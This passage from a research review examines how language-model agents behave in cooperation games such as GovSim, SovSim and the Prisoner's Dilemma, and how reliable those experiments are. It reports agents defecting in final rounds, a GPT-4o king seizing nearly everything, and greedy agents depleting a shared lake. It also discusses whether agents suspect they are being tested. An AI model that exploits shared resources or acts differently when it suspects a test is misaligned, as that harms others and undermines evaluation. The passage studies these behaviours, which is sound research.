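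Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to where people start accepting offers in the ordinary game. It appears to have recalled the human result.

Bin Tareaf also changed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always gave a higher payoff than defecting. Three of ten models still defected in the final round, although they had nothing to gain. In SovSim, GPT-4o's king took nearly everything in round 12. The king gained by this, so it may have calculated that this was the better choice or followed a remembered habit of defecting at the end. A version in which taking everything in the last round earns the king less would distinguish these explanations.

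There is also evidence of reasoning in language models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments adapted to their opponents and to the game's likely length. It argues that they could not have memorised so many new situations. The models' written explanations are weaker evidence, since a model can write a plausible reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

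An agent could recognise that it is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma and still treat the outcome as real, or suspect that it is in an experiment without knowing which one. Masumori and Ikegami's starving GPT-4o agents attacked less when the prompt called the situation a game, which suggests that believing this could affect behaviour. But the prompt supplied that belief, so the result does not show how often agents form it themselves. Researchers can ask a model in a separate session to name the experiment from its instructions, as Bin Tareaf did. They could also ask whether the situation seems real, to check whether the model suspects a test, though the question may itself suggest the answer.

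### Copies, mixed groups and larger groups

Copies of one model share its tendencies, so those tendencies can be stronger in a group of copies. Ye and colleagues found that changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points when it played against four fixed strategies. When two copies played each other, the shift was 75 points, probably because each copy's defection gave the other a reason to defect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the shift was smaller between copies than against the fixed strategies. A test of a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a group will behave.

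Mixing models can help or harm, depending on the game. In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, mixed groups escaped deadlock more often, perhaps because a stalled project needs only a few willing contributors to get started. In the mixed GovSim groups of Curvo and colleagues, a minority of weaker agents could ruin the lake, since a few greedy agents can deplete a shared resource.

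Group size changes the incentives too. In GovSim's fishery, an agent that catches one ton too many bears 0.4 tons of the later loss if five agents share that loss equally, but would bear only 0.04 tons if 50 agents did. Results from groups of five may therefore make restraint look easier than it would be in a large population.

Small errors also do not always cancel out when there are many agents. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents and rewrote the agents' personas from bullet points into prose. This clearly changed how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinions when the model was GPT-5.2, but made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5.

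The results may also not carry over to longer interactions, since GovSim and SovSim end after twelve rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in four games for 500 rounds. Letting agents see more of the history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Agents that preserve a lake for twelve months might not preserve it for decades, especially if they can still see old defections.

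### What five runs can establish

If all five runs survive, the observed survival rate is 100 percent, but the true rate could be much lower. Suppose each run survives independently with probability p. Five survivals in a row then have a probability of p⁵. The lower end of the exact 95 percent binomial interval is the value at which this probability falls to 2.5 percent:

p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.478.

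The interval for the survival rate runs from 47.8 to 100 percent. A group that survives only half the time would still survive five times in a row about once in 32 attempts.

| Runs, all of which survived | 95% interval for the true survival rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29.2% to 100% |
| 5 | 47.8% to 100% |
| 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 30 | 88.4% to 100% |
| 72 | 95.0% to 100% |

Five runs per condition can still be enough to detect a very large difference. In SovSim, GPT-5 groups survived all five runs among equals and none of the five with a king. If the king made no difference, a split at least this extreme would occur only about 0.8 percent of the time. Groups of o3 agents survived all five runs among equals and two of the five with a king. A split at least that extreme would occur about 17 percent of the time, so chance could easily explain it.

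These calculations assume independent runs, but Borah's runs were often nearly identical. More runs also cannot correct for an unrepresentative prompt. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, but if they had tested only the plain persona, they would still have missed the collapse in cooperation under the descriptive one. With a fixed budget, a few runs under each of several wordings may reveal more than many runs under one.

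### Language models in place of people

Some researchers use language-model agents as substitutes for human participants. Bin Tareaf's comparison of twelve models with published human results gives little support for this practice in cooperation games. People cooperate in roughly 20 to 50 percent of decisions in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, while each model cooperated either much more often or hardly at all.

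In the public goods game, people typically contribute about half of what they have at first and about 15 percent by the end. Eight of eleven language models came close to the human figure in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven of them increased their contributions over time. A much simpler program, which contributes more when others do, reduced its contributions from 48 to 7 percent, following the human pattern better than most of the language models did.

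Allowing punishment usually makes people contribute more. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. These were mostly small models that run on a single graphics card, so larger ones may behave more like people.

Models and people may behave differently even when their average contributions are similar. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people in the original experiment. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. People and models might therefore respond quite differently if rewards were removed or one member could punish more strongly. Human and GPT-4o kings also differed in SovSim, which is a reason for similar caution in generalising results about power.

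*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people across many games and found that both chose the standard game-theoretic action less often as games became more complex. The correlation was about −0.4 for most of the models and −0.44 for people. This similarity supports using models to find out which games are hard, but not to predict how much a human group will cooperate.

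If the aim is to learn how artificial agents will treat each other, it matters less whether the results match human behavior. The prompts, tools and partners in the experiment then need to resemble those the agents will have when deployed.

### What simulations make possible

The same tests that reveal these weaknesses also show the main advantage of simulations, which is that researchers can repeat an entire experiment with one detail changed. Bin Tareaf's agents, for example, had to agree on a name from a list of ten, and at first they seemed to agree without negotiating. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list in a different order. Seven of eight models still agreed in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long and showed signs of negotiating, so the original explanation for their agreement was wrong.

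Simulations also allow experiments that would be impractical with people. Han and colleagues varied the stakes by a factor of 100,000, and Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card. Researchers can keep the same version of an open-weight model, but companies may update or withdraw commercial models, which makes experiments with them harder to repeat exactly.

The most useful way to study how cooperation is lost is to copy a group partway through a run. Researchers could save a GovSim group after six months of stable fishing, including the agents' memories, and continue it several times from that point. In some continuations the lake would regrow more slowly, in others one agent would be allowed to fish last and without a limit, and in the rest nothing would change. Because all the groups would share the same history of cooperation, any consistent difference between them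 would have to come from the new conditions.
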